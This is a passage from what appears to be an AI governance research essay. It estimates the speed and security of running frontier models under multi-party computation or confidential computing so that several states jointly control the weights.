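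The host country or site operator would then have physical access to every share. If it seized the machines of both parties while they were running, it could reconstruct the weights. Each state could keep its machine in a locked room with its own guards and sensors, and set it to erase its shares if someone broke in. The states would also have to shield the machines, since power use and radio emissions can reveal what a computer is processing. The host could always stop the model by cutting the electricity, but the states could resume elsewhere if each kept a spare copy of its share at home.

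States prepared to rely on this much physical security could consider running the model without MPC on GPUs that support confidential computing. These GPUs encrypt data in use and provide evidence of which program is running. *From Models to Services* reports that the slowdown on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs is less than 7 percent for most queries and close to zero for large models and long texts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also lists this approach as a way to share control over a model, but calls it hypothetical for now.

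The choice between the two depends on what happens when a protection fails. With confidential computing, all the states rely on the same chips and their manufacturer, and one successful attack could expose the whole model. *From Models to Services* notes that researchers have repeatedly found side-channel attacks on this kind of hardware. With MPC, an attacker who breaks into one state's machine gets only random-looking numbers. Each state can also build and inspect its own machine without trusting the others' hardware. States could combine the two by running MPC between machines that use confidential computing, so an attacker would have to defeat the hardware protection at least twice.

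Slow batch use is the only option that keeps a frontier-scale model on machines in distant capitals. It could suit a few important questions with short answers, such as a safety evaluation or a technical analysis for a treaty body. It would be too slow for AI agents, which have to read the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent that wrote 200 tokens per step would take more than two days for each step.

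### What governance proposals assume about speed

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of states develop artificial general intelligence together. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the consent of two thirds of these members. The aim is to stop the United States, which would host half of the computing power, from taking over the project.

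The proposal does not mention inference speed, which its scheme would not reduce. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir secret sharing for the weights. The states would combine their shares once, and the model would then run normally at full speed. But after decryption, whoever controls the data centre can read the weights, so secret sharing protects the model only while it is in storage. After that, the proposal relies on kill switches in the data centres. A variant gives each founding member its own GPUs, which it could destroy if others broke the agreement.

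To keep the weights secret during use as well, the states would have to run the model under MPC. Under the two-thirds rule, six of the nine founding members would have to agree, so any five could collude without learning the weights. Simple multiplication with Shamir shares would then require 11 parties, two more than there are, so the states would need either a dishonest-majority protocol or a lower threshold. With a threshold of five, all nine would have to take part in each multiplication, and any one of them could stop the model.

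Earlier proposals consider control over each use of a model. Bluemke and colleagues suggest MPC for this purpose but give no speed. One of their examples is opening especially sensitive models to outside researchers only when several parties approve, which would involve few queries and could tolerate long delays. Another is sharing the profits from a jointly built model, which would require a commercial service and therefore far more capacity than the estimate allows.

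*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* gives a slowdown factor of 100. Kimi K3 generates 62 tokens per second, so this factor implies about 1.6 seconds per token. That is close to the estimate for short texts in one building, once the keys are in place. But the factor does not account for the distance between states, and the estimate between capitals is 17 minutes per token, about 600 times longer.

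Martic and colleagues overestimated traffic. Their figure of more than 16 bytes per multiplication would mean at least 6.5 terabytes per token for the 405B model, over 4,000 times the 1.5 gigabytes estimated here. Their paper does not discuss the delay from exchanging messages between distant parties, which would be the main obstacle for states that keep their machines within their own borders.
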